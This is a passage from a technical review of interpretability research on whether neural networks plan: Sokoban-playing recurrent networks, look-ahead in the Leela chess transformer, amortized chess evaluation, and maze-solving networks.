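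The two routes differ only at A, which now has one arrow pointing down and one pointing right. Suppose both arrows have a strength of 0.5. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, so this example uses $m=1.6$ for "down", $m=1.5$ for "right" and $s=0.5$ for both. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the other terms.

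| Update | "Down" on A | "Right" on A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.55 | −0.20 |

A tiny bias has decided which route wins. "Right" on A is now negative, and the extension kernels pass this on to B and then to C, weakening the rest of the losing route. The real network also caps its activations, so those for the winning route don't grow forever.

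Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with the same choice between two routes. Both routes were active in the network during the first time step, and only one remained by the end of the second. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the network uses those connections to choose a route, at least in that level.

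### Pruning a blocked route

If there is now a wall on G, the route through D and F no longer works, because a box pushed to F would be stuck in a corner. Nothing starts a route on G, and pushing right from F would run into the wall, so "right" on F becomes negative. The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones, so D weakens, then "down" on A weakens, and "right" becomes stronger than "down" despite the bias against it. The same weights extend and erase routes, so the network needs no separate procedure for backtracking.

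The researchers traced this process in a 20-by-20-square level. A route growing backwards from the target went straight at a junction, turned and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread from the wall back along the route until a different branch took over at the junction. This branch connected with the route growing from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the failed route remained and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

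They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding stuck boxes. This is plausible, but they didn't check it by repeating the measurement without those cases.

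The same account explains a failure on large boards. Activations fade as a route gets longer, and in a 40 by 40 level the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 by 40 level and raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its more detailed appendix gives 1.2 and shows that 1.4 can trap the plan in a loop. Being able to predict which weights to strengthen is a good sign that the explanation is correct.

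### What remains unexplained

The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Nobody has explained what determines when it switches between boxes, and nothing in the extension kernels accounts for it. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the network's plan for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabeled channels may be involved, although Taufeeque and colleagues say these are not very useful to the network.

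The detailed analysis covers a single trained network. An automatic method found similar path channels in four others that differed only in their random starting weights. These networks had the same kind of extension kernels and, in most cases, the same competition between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with those assigned by hand (an F1 score of 73.7% for box and player channels), so the main parts recur, but some details may not. Other architectures may work differently.

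### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues think the network performs a parallel form of bidirectional search, a standard method that extends routes from both the start and the goal until they meet. Ordinary programs extend one route at a time, but this network can update every square at once. Sokoban suits the method because boxes and targets are obvious places to start routes.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar plans but leaned toward the view that the network wasn't searching. They count a process as search only if it compares several plans by value. They had seen the network replace one plan with another, but they hadn't found two plans present at the same time or any mechanism for comparing them.

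The researchers had also looked for the values of individual plans. A probe on activations averaged over the whole board explained at least 95% of the variation in the network's estimate of future reward. Probes on single squares did much worse, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were reading the values of different plans. They concluded that the whole-board probe was probably just counting the squares the player would step on. If so, the network calculates its estimate from the plan it already has, which wouldn't help it choose between plans.

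A probe on their ResNet, which has no recurrence, predicted future box pushes on medium levels with an F1 score of 84.5%. Yet the ResNet recomputes its plan from scratch on every move and plays worse than the recurrent network. A network can evidently contain a detailed plan without being able to improve it much, so finding a plan in its activations doesn't show that it searched for one.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 analysis answers the first of the earlier objections. In the level with two equal routes, the network represents both at once and suppresses one. The second objection is harder to answer. They argue that an arrow's strength is something like a value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the strongest one. But each move loses 0.1 points, and the arrows' strengths don't appear to reflect that penalty.

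They tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the hidden state, each two squares short of the target. One would take 13 steps and the other seven. The network chose the longer route because its last stretch was straight, so its activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes only because they tend to connect to the target first.

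That doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest search algorithms, doesn't compare the lengths of finished routes either. It spreads outwards one step at a time and takes the first route that reaches the goal. The network does something similar for a single box. It extends several possible routes, abandons the ones that hit obstacles and keeps one that connects the box to a target. This would satisfy the 2024 definition, which allows partial plans, if being able to reach a target counts as a value.

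There is much less evidence that the network compares whole plans for a level. When its arrows sent two boxes to the same target, they could not be a complete plan, and the network then changed one of the routes. It seems to build a single plan and repair it. This also fits a strange result from Bush and colleagues, who removed a wall in the middle of a level to open a shorter route. The network sometimes switched to the new route but sometimes kept the old one, perhaps because it stops searching once a box has a complete route.

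Comparing whole plans would matter most when the order of the boxes matters. A box's route may become impossible once another box has moved, and the arrows mostly don't show which box goes first. The network does hold some information about order, since the 2024 probes could identify the next box to move with an F1 score of 74.2%. But editing that information rarely changed what the agent did (15.1% of the time at best). To show that the network searches over whole plans, researchers would need to find two different orders in its hidden state at the same time and identify what makes it choose between them.

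## When planning appears during training

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that had finished training. To find out when a network learns to plan, researchers save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and run the same tests on each. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) did this in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* for the DRC(3,3) that FAR AI trained for two billion steps, where a step is one move in the game.

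### The planning effect

They measured how much each checkpoint gained from thinking steps. If $p_n(t)$ is the share of levels that the network solves with $n$ thinking steps after $t$ steps of training, the planning effect is

$$E(t) = p_8(t) - p_0(t).$$

The effect was already strong after 70 million steps, 3.5% of the way through training. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present the curve only as a graph, but they report that six thinking steps added 4.7 percentage points on medium levels in the finished network, and eight did no better. The effect on medium levels had therefore fallen to at most 4.7 points by the end of training.

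The network was still a mediocre player when the effect appeared. The table shows how often it and the ResNet solved levels without thinking steps. Ordinary levels are new levels of the same kind as the training levels.

| Training steps | DRC, ordinary | DRC, medium | ResNet, ordinary | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
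| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

The DRC learned to benefit from extra time long before it became good at medium levels. After 100 million steps, it still failed more than half of them.

The team trained five copies from different random starting weights and picked one for the main analysis. Success rates varied widely between copies and fluctuated during training, so another copy might well reach the same point before or after 70 million steps.

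### Why the effect shrinks on medium levels

The curve could be falling because the network gradually stops planning, or just because it has fewer failures left to fix. The DRC failed 52.1% of medium levels after 100 million training steps and 23.4% at the end of training, when thinking steps fixed about a fifth of its failures on balance. If they had also fixed a fifth at 100 million steps, the effect would have been 10.4 percentage points at that stage and less than half that by the end, even though the network was using extra time just as well.

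This explanation is incomplete, because the network also came to fail fewer hard levels, yet the planning effect on those levels grew. A better explanation is that a level typically goes through three stages. The network first fails it with or without thinking steps, then solves it only with them, and finally solves it without them. Only levels in the middle stage add to the planning effect. Late in training, many medium levels have left that stage, while hard levels are still entering it (the finished network solves only 42.8% of them). The network could therefore have been getting better at planning throughout training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that training discourages the planning effect on easier levels, but the curve alone isn't enough to establish that.

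A level might reach the final stage because the network has learned better heuristics, plans faster, or takes the time it needs by pacing. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect a mixture of better heuristics and better-timed pacing.

Heuristics probably did not replace planning. If they had, the plan in the hidden state should have faded or stopped mattering, but FAR AI's fully trained network played far worse without its path channels. Heuristics could still have improved alongside the plan, for instance by providing better starting routes.

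Faster planning is a plausible explanation for the decline in the planning effect, but it is hard to confirm from these results. The finished network can choose between two routes within two time steps, but confirming the explanation would require knowing whether earlier checkpoints took longer. If pacing explains the decline, the network should walk in circles more often as the planning effect falls. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could not check this because they counted circles only in the finished network.

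### When the plan becomes readable

Bush and colleagues tracked the plan itself during training. They saved a checkpoint of their own DRC(3,3) every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and trained new probes for each checkpoint because each one plays differently. They also gave each checkpoint five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels and counted how many more levels it solved.

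The probes could read the arrows early in training. They improved most within those 50 million steps, although they did somewhat better on the fully trained agent. Checkpoints with clearer arrows also gained more from thinking steps, and these steps began to help reliably only once the arrows in the agent's last layer were well formed.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since almost anything that improves with practice will correlate with anything else that does. No probe could predict what an erratic agent will do, so the scores would rise as the agent's play became more consistent, even if it never planned. Repeating the comparison with probes on the raw board at every checkpoint would help rule this out. The count of additional levels may also overstate the benefit of thinking steps. An appendix defines it as the levels that the agent fails by default but solves with thinking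 steps, which leaves out any levels that thinking makes it lose. In FAR AI's finished network, such losses cancelled about a third of the gains.

A further test by Bush and colleagues avoids part of the problem. They read each checkpoint's plan after the first and fifteenth passes of its thinking time, and measured how much more accurate it had become. The checkpoints that could improve their plans were also the ones that solved more levels with thinking steps. Consistent play can't easily explain this, because the test compares two plans by the same agent on the same levels, before it has made a move.

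None of this shows when the plan starts to control the agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues edited activations only in trained agents, so the arrows could have become readable before they influenced behaviour. Making the same edits at each checkpoint would show when that influence began.

Planning seems to emerge quickly but not instantly. In Bush and colleagues' agent, the arrows grew clearer over the same period in which thinking steps began to help, and kept improving slowly afterwards. Both teams saw the change within the first 50 to 70 million steps, even though one trained for eight times as long as the other and used a penalty per move ten times as large. That agreement is encouraging, but it rests on one network from each team. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also mention that another group's replication of the DRC learned considerably more slowly, so the timing probably depends on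 details of the training.

### When pacing is worth the penalty

Training produced a network that walks in circles even though every move loses points. A rough calculation with FAR AI's rewards shows when a circle gains the network more points than it loses.

Suppose a successful attempt puts boxes on targets at moves 12, 18, 24 and 30. A failed attempt places the first three boxes at the same times and then wanders until move 105, close to the average time limit in training. Discounting a reward $k$ moves away by $0.97^k$, success and failure are worth

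$$S = 0.97^{12}+0.97^{18}+0.97^{24}+11\times0.97^{30}-0.1\sum_{k=1}^{30}0.97^k \approx 4.2$$

$$F = 0.97^{12}+0.97^{18}+0.97^{24}-0.1\sum_{k=1}^{105}0.97^k \approx -1.3$$

An agent that solves the level with probability $p$ can expect $V = pS + (1-p)F$. A four-move circle costs about 0.37 points in penalties and delays everything that follows, which multiplies its value by $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$. In return, the network gets twelve more passes, which raise its chance of success by some amount $\Delta$. The circle is worthwhile if

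$$0.97^4\,[V+\Delta(S-F)]-0.37 > V.$$

| Chance of success without the circle | Increase needed for the circle to pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points |
| 50% | 11 points |
| 76.6% (the average on medium levels) | 14 points |
| 90% | 16 points, which is impossible |

Circling on every medium level would therefore lose reward, since even six thinking steps raise the success rate by only 4.7 points on average. On most ordinary levels, the trained network almost always succeeds, so circling prevents too few failures to make up for the reward it loses. Circling increases reward when the network is likely to fail and a little more computation would make a large difference.

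The network seems to pace selectively. The FAR AI team recorded 13,702 circles in 50,000 medium levels, so the network circled in at most about 27% of them. If it tends to pace while its plan is unsettled, it will spend more time on levels that need more computation, without having to judge their difficulty.

Reward training can produce this habit without rewarding thought directly. Guez and colleagues describe the basic update, which changes the network's weights in the direction

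$$(g-v)\,\nabla\log\pi(a).$$

Here $g$ is the return, or discounted future reward, that followed a move, $v$ is the network's estimate of that return, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability the network gave to the move. Suppose the network happens to circle before solving a level where its estimate is low. The return exceeds the estimate, so the update makes circling more likely in similar positions. On an easy level, circling only lowers the return, so the update makes it less likely.

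The size of the penalty matters little. With DeepMind's penalty of 0.01 per move, a circle at even odds would need to add about 12 points instead of 11. The lower penalty reduces the loss from circling, but it also reduces the loss from wandering around after a failure, and circling still delays later rewards.

### Irreversible moves

Whether the agent can recover from a mistake matters much more. Suppose the agent will certainly make a bad push unless it thinks first. Under the same assumptions, if the push would ruin the level, a four-move circle is worthwhile even if it prevents the mistake only 4% of the time. If the agent could undo the damage in six moves, the circle would have to prevent the mistake about 65% of the time. Sokoban therefore gives a network an unusually strong reason to think before it acts. Training the same network on a version that allows pulling would test whether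 irreversible mistakes are also why it learns to plan.

The closest evidence comes from other games. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a random maze while ghosts chase it. The player can recover from most wrong turns, but not from being caught. Using probes, the researchers found little sign of a route for the rest of the game. They were better able to decode which squares the player would visit in the next 16 moves, and these often formed a path to a power pill or to a ghost that the player could eat.

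A shorter plan makes sense when the ghosts keep moving, because a long one would soon be out of date. But Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary, and they did not edit the activations to see whether the agent would follow the path. Mini PacMan also differs from Sokoban in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of irreversible moves.

Guez and colleagues found that DRC networks did well in several other games, including Boxworld, where opening the wrong box can leave the player stuck. After 200 million steps, the DRC solved about 80% of Boxworld levels and the best ResNet about 50%. In a game that involves finding a path through a grid of obstacles, the DRC solved 99% of levels after ten million steps. A network with a built-in planning structure learned faster at first, solving 80% after one million steps compared with the DRC's 30%, but finished at 97%. These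 results show that the design is useful beyond Sokoban, but not whether the networks planned.

### Number and difficulty of levels

Varied levels should favour planning because a network can't memorise a separate solution for each one. Guez and colleagues trained DRC networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 Sokoban levels and tested them on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. DRC(3,3) relied less on memorised solutions even though it had about 300,000 more parameters in which to store them.

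Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues suspect that a large collection helps because its levels range gradually from easy to hard. A network that never solves a level by chance gets little useful feedback from it. Variety may therefore help partly because some levels are easy enough for a network to solve by chance early in training.

These results fit the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which varied environments favour search. However, good heuristics also work on new levels, so comparing how much each network gained from thinking steps would test more directly whether variety leads to planning.

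Harder training levels also seem to help networks learn to plan. Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of medium levels after a billion steps of training on medium levels. FAR AI's network, which trained on ordinary levels, solved 70.4% of them after the same number of steps. The gap is large, though the two training setups also differed in other ways. A network can earn most of the available reward on ordinary levels without planning far ahead, so training on them does less to reinforce planning.

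### Recurrence and size

A DRC can do nine layers' worth of computation per move by stacking nine different layers, running one layer nine times, or combining the two, as DRC(3,3) does. Bush and colleagues trained the stacked version, DRC(9,1), and the repeated version, DRC(1,9), for 100 million steps each. DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of new levels, and five thinking steps let it solve another 5.3% of medium levels. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new levels and gained only 0.8% from the thinking steps.

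Both DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,9) had plans that probes could read and edits could change. DRC(1,9)'s plan even became more accurate during thinking time, so it is surprising that the network gained so little from the extra time. A network can therefore have readable plans without benefiting much from more time, even though the two may have appeared together in DRC(3,3). With only one set of recurrent weights, DRC(1,9) might be able to refine a simple plan but not find the cleverer one that a difficult level requires.

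Guez and colleagues also found that repetition alone was less effective. DRC(9,1) learned slowly at first but ended up about as good as DRC(3,3) on ordinary levels, and better when both trained on medium ones (94% against 91.5%). Using more layers with different weights seems to help a network use its computation better than repeating one layer for the same number of updates.

A network can form a plan without recurrence. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and found that its arrows became clearer from one block to the next. The arrows for boxes were most readable around the tenth block and those for the player around the sixteenth, so the network may plan where the boxes should go before it plans the player's route. Editing the arrows could change the player's route as intended, especially in the first block, but the edits had to be four times as strong as in DRC(3,3).

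Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared checkpoints of their DRC and their own, shallower ResNet, and found that checkpoints that did equally well on ordinary levels also did about equally well on harder ones. The DRC solved 95.4% of ordinary levels after 100 million steps, and the ResNet reached the same rate after a billion. At those points, the DRC solved 47.9% of medium levels and the ResNet solved 50%. If only the DRC had learned to plan, it should have had a clear advantage on the medium levels. It seems more likely that both learned to plan, and that the ResNet needed about ten times as much training to do it equally well.

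## Look-ahead in chess and maze networks

The ResNets that play Sokoban carry nothing over from one move to the next, yet they seem to form plans within a single forward pass. Chess is a harder test of whether networks without a recurrent state can plan. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It normally combines its network with a search program, but the network can also play alone by choosing the move it rates highest. A slightly smaller version of the network has reached ratings above 2600 this way on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

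The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens, so each square has its own activations in every layer. It scores a move using the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The network has no built-in search procedure, but it learned to imitate the results of search from games in which a search program chose the moves. It is therefore a real example of the hard case that Guez and colleagues raised, a deep network that imitates a planner.

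### A future move inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for planning by Leela in positions likely to require it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move, and used a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less while Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was a single line of play to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

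Each side's turn counts as a separate move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent the second. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. If Leela computes the rook move before playing the knight move, its activations on h4 should matter more than those on most other squares.

To test this, the researchers used activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this lowered the probability of the correct move, the original activations for that square held information the move depended on. They chose changes that spoiled the correct move for Leela but barely affected the weak network, to pick out calculations that simple heuristics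 miss.

In the early layers, the square where the two boards differed mattered most. In the last layers, it was the first move's landing square, where the network reads off its answer. In between, the third move's landing square mattered most. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

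Information about the third move can affect the choice only if it reaches the first move's squares. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often links the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

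Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When one of these pieces made the third move, they blocked the heads for that piece from carrying information out of the square where it would land. In 60% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for a different piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

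This last result is the best evidence that Leela plans. A network that had memorised common combinations might represent the third move along with the first, but it would be less likely to compute what a rook on h4 would attack in this position before a rook has moved there.

The researchers also trained a probe to identify the third move. It takes the activations $h_{t_1}$ on the first move's landing square $t_1$ and scores every square $y$ by

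$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c,$$

where the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$ are learned. This is nearly the same calculation that an attention head uses to link two squares. The probe's accuracy in finding the third move's landing square peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

However, the puzzles were a favourable sample, because Leela had solved all of them and the opponent's replies were mostly forced. An ordinary position may have no single third move to predict. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replied on the square where the player had just landed, compared with 47% of the puzzles before filtering. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17% of selected puzzles.

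### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most kinds of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe could read the seventh move only slightly better from Leela than from a random network, so that move is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

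L12H12 also carries information about these later moves, especially when the opponent replies on the square the player just moved to and the player then moves to a different one. The head responds to this pattern on moves one to three, three to five and, more weakly, five to seven. This reuse of one mechanism at different points in a line suggests that Leela can chain steps together without having to store every combination whole. But L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head matters more when it doesn't, which looks more like several specialised search procedures than one general one. Cruz says the results can't establish whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

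Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether Leela considers alternatives. Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where Leela gave two first moves similar probabilities and predicted a particular reply and follow-up to each. Only about 600 qualified. Damaging Leela's activations at the square of the third move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line.

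This suggests that each first move draws support from its own continuation, and that both continuations are present in the same forward pass. It doesn't show that Leela compares the two moves in a separate step, because the probabilities add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises its main rival's. In Sokoban, researchers have found two rival routes for one box but not two rival plans for a whole level. The chess evidence goes a little further, though each of the four groups that Cruz analysed contained only 36 to 111 puzzles.

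In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network into simpler components and traced which ones contributed to each candidate move. They found that the pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. The output design encourages this, since the network scores each move from its own pair of squares.

In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace the error to components that exaggerate the defensive importance of a pawn on g2. Checking one move ahead would have found the mate, so any look-ahead the network does doesn't reliably determine its choice of move.

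### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues to see how its preferred move changes from layer to layer. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and let the final part of the network pick a move from what was left. They then had these cut-off versions play one another and calculated each version's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength.

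| Last layer used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Most of the playing strength appears in the last three layers. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the input alone favoured queen moves, the early layers favoured greedy captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. Only the full network chose the correct knight sacrifice. The network's probabilities stayed about equally spread out from layer to layer, so the later layers were changing which moves it favoured, not just raising the probability of an early choice.

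The timing fits the look-ahead account, since L12H12 brings information about the third move to the first move's square just as playing strength begins to climb. This evidence is only suggestive, because the final part of the network was trained on the output of layer 14 and may understate what earlier layers have computed.

In some puzzles, an intermediate layer has the right answer but the full network picks a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters otherwise similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, which gave 23,601 solved puzzles. The forgotten puzzles still showed evidence of look-ahead. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and cutting the same link in L12H12 lowered the odds of the correct move. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

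Sandmann and colleagues think the network played a different move because a learned preference for safe play overrode its calculation. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. To test their explanation, they changed the activations in layer 13 to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

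That figure probably overstates the case. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive should help whether or not it had already found the solution. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Judging from the reported percentages, these made up nearly half of the 519 puzzles gained. Some of the benefit evidently comes from a general shift in style. Even so, the forgotten puzzles are good evidence that a network can represent a winning line and use it in its calculations without playing it.

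### Strong chess from stored evaluations

A network that could judge each move accurately might play well without working out any sequence of moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to build such a player. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest conventional chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. They then trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. It plays by rating each legal move and choosing the best.

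| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have memorised most of the puzzle answers, because only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that it learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation.

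This shows that a program can play chess very well without a search algorithm outside its network. Ruoss and colleagues did not examine what happens inside the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that the transformer resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may have learned look-ahead too.

The transformer sometimes wanders in winning positions, perhaps starting a mate in five when a mate in three is available and then switching to another idea. This weakness is little evidence either way about whether it looks ahead, because the training data labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. Even a network that calculated every line perfectly would have learned to treat all forced mates as equal.

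The effect of depth is also ambiguous. Among small versions with equal numbers of parameters, the 8-layer version solved 79.5% of puzzles and the 4-layer version solved 40.5%, but going from 16 layers to 32 didn't improve results. Search would need several layers to work through a line of moves, but so would a complicated evaluation that never represents a future move. The 2-layer version also beat the 4-layer one, so some of the variation may be unrelated to depth.

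A better test would replace the network's representation of a future move with a different move. If the network looks ahead, replacing the third move should make it choose a first move that prepares for the new one. If it relies on stored evaluations, there should be no representation of a particular future move to replace. Bush et al. did something similar with routes in Sokoban. Jenner et al. and Cruz damaged information about future moves but did not replace it with a chosen alternative, so their evidence is somewhat weaker.

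Comparing pairs of positions that match every familiar pattern equally well but differ in whether the line works would also help. Jenner and colleagues approximated this with their weak network. But Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could easily contain heuristics that the weak network lacks, and some of the apparent calculation in their puzzles could be those heuristics.

Tests on unfamiliar positions could also separate the two explanations. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes such tests of a transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues' method, including games with shuffled starting pieces. Good play in these games would suggest that the model does not rely on memorised openings, but many tactical patterns survive the shuffling, so researchers would still need evidence from inside the network.

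### Filling in dead ends

A network can find the way through many mazes by dead-end filling, a method that never follows a route from the start. It fills in every open square that has fewer than two open neighbours, except the start and the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. Mazes are therefore a less obvious place to study planning than they seem, even though solving one means finding a sequence of moves to a goal.

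In this maze, S is the start and G is the goal:

$$\begin{array}{cccc}
S & A & B & C\\
\text{wall} & D & \text{wall} & E\\
F & H & \text{wall} & \text{wall}\\
\text{wall} & I & J & G
\end{array}$$

In the first round, E and F each have one open neighbour, so both become walls. C then has only B beside it, so C becomes a wall in the second round. B becomes a wall in the third round for the same reason. Every remaining square except S and G now has two open neighbours, so the process stops. The remaining squares, S, A, D, H, I, J and G, form the solution.

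The method always works in a maze without cycles, because such a maze has exactly one route between any two squares. Each square between the ends of that route keeps an open neighbour on either side, so it never fills in. All other squares are on side branches, which fill in completely, starting from their tips.

The method suits neural networks because each square needs to know only about its neighbours. Writing $o_x = 1$ if square $x$ is open and $0$ if it is not, one round is

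$$o'_x = \begin{cases} o_x & \text{if at least two neighbours of } x \text{ are open}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with the start and goal fixed at 1. A convolutional layer can apply this rule to the whole board at once, so the number of layers a network needs depends on the longest dead end.

With the wall square between E and G open, there are two routes to the goal, one through B and one through D, and they form a cycle. Dead-end filling removes F and then stops, leaving both routes open. It cannot choose between them, even if one is much longer or more dangerous.

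More fundamentally, it is a poor model of planning in general because it treats the maze as a fixed map. In Sokoban, each push changes which squares are open, and in chess the opponent also changes the board. A map with a separate square for every possible game position would be far too large to fill in, so a planner has to predict the results of its actions and examine only a small part of that map.

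But a network that fills in dead ends would pass several of the usual tests for planning. It would do better with more rounds of computation, a probe could read its route in advance, and editing that route could change the path it takes. Passing these tests in mazes is therefore weaker evidence of planning than passing them in Sokoban.

### The cheese-seeking network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner et al., 2023) examines a network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Turner and colleagues interpret this as competition between a drive towards the cheese and a drive towards the corner, each varying in strength with the context.

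They could also steer the network. They ran it on the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. When they later subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the mouse often behaved as though the cheese were hidden. In a few mazes the subtraction had a different effect, so "hide the cheese" describes it only approximately.

Garriga-Alonso replied that mazes select only weakly for planning, so finding a bundle of drives in a maze network is weak evidence about networks whose tasks demand planning. Dead-end filling supports his point, since it shows how much of a maze simple local rules can solve. Sokoban selects much more strongly for planning because some pushes cannot be undone.

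The two positions are also more compatible than they seem, because Turner and colleagues' evidence is mostly about where the mouse is trying to go. A network could have two competing destinations and still plan a route to whichever one it ends up pursuing.

### Maze-solving transformers

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes written as text. The input lists the connected pairs of squares in random order, then the start and the goal, and the model writes out the path one square at a time. The two models they studied each had six layers and about 19 million parameters. One solved 96.6% of mazes and the other 94.3%.

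In both models, attention heads in the first layer gather the two squares of each connection and store them together at the semicolon that follows. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, and found features that stand for individual connections. Switching on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze often made the model write a path that used that connection. This worked 35% of the time in the more accurate model. Switching features off worked less well, and it always failed in the more accurate model because the test mazes contained more connections than that model could handle.

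These edits show that the models build and use a map of the maze, but Spies and colleagues did not identify how the models find a path on it. The mazes have no cycles, so a wrong turn at the first fork makes the answer wrong. The models must therefore usually work out which branch leads to the goal before they write the turn at that fork.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies transformers in another kind of maze task, where they must choose an action from a memory of places they have visited. If such a model traced a path to the goal, it should use information about the places in between when it chooses. The study removed the memories of those places and looked for signs that the model relied on them. It found none, and concluded that the model did not use path planning, either on open grids or in branching mazes. A model can therefore find its goal from stored experience without working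 through the route.

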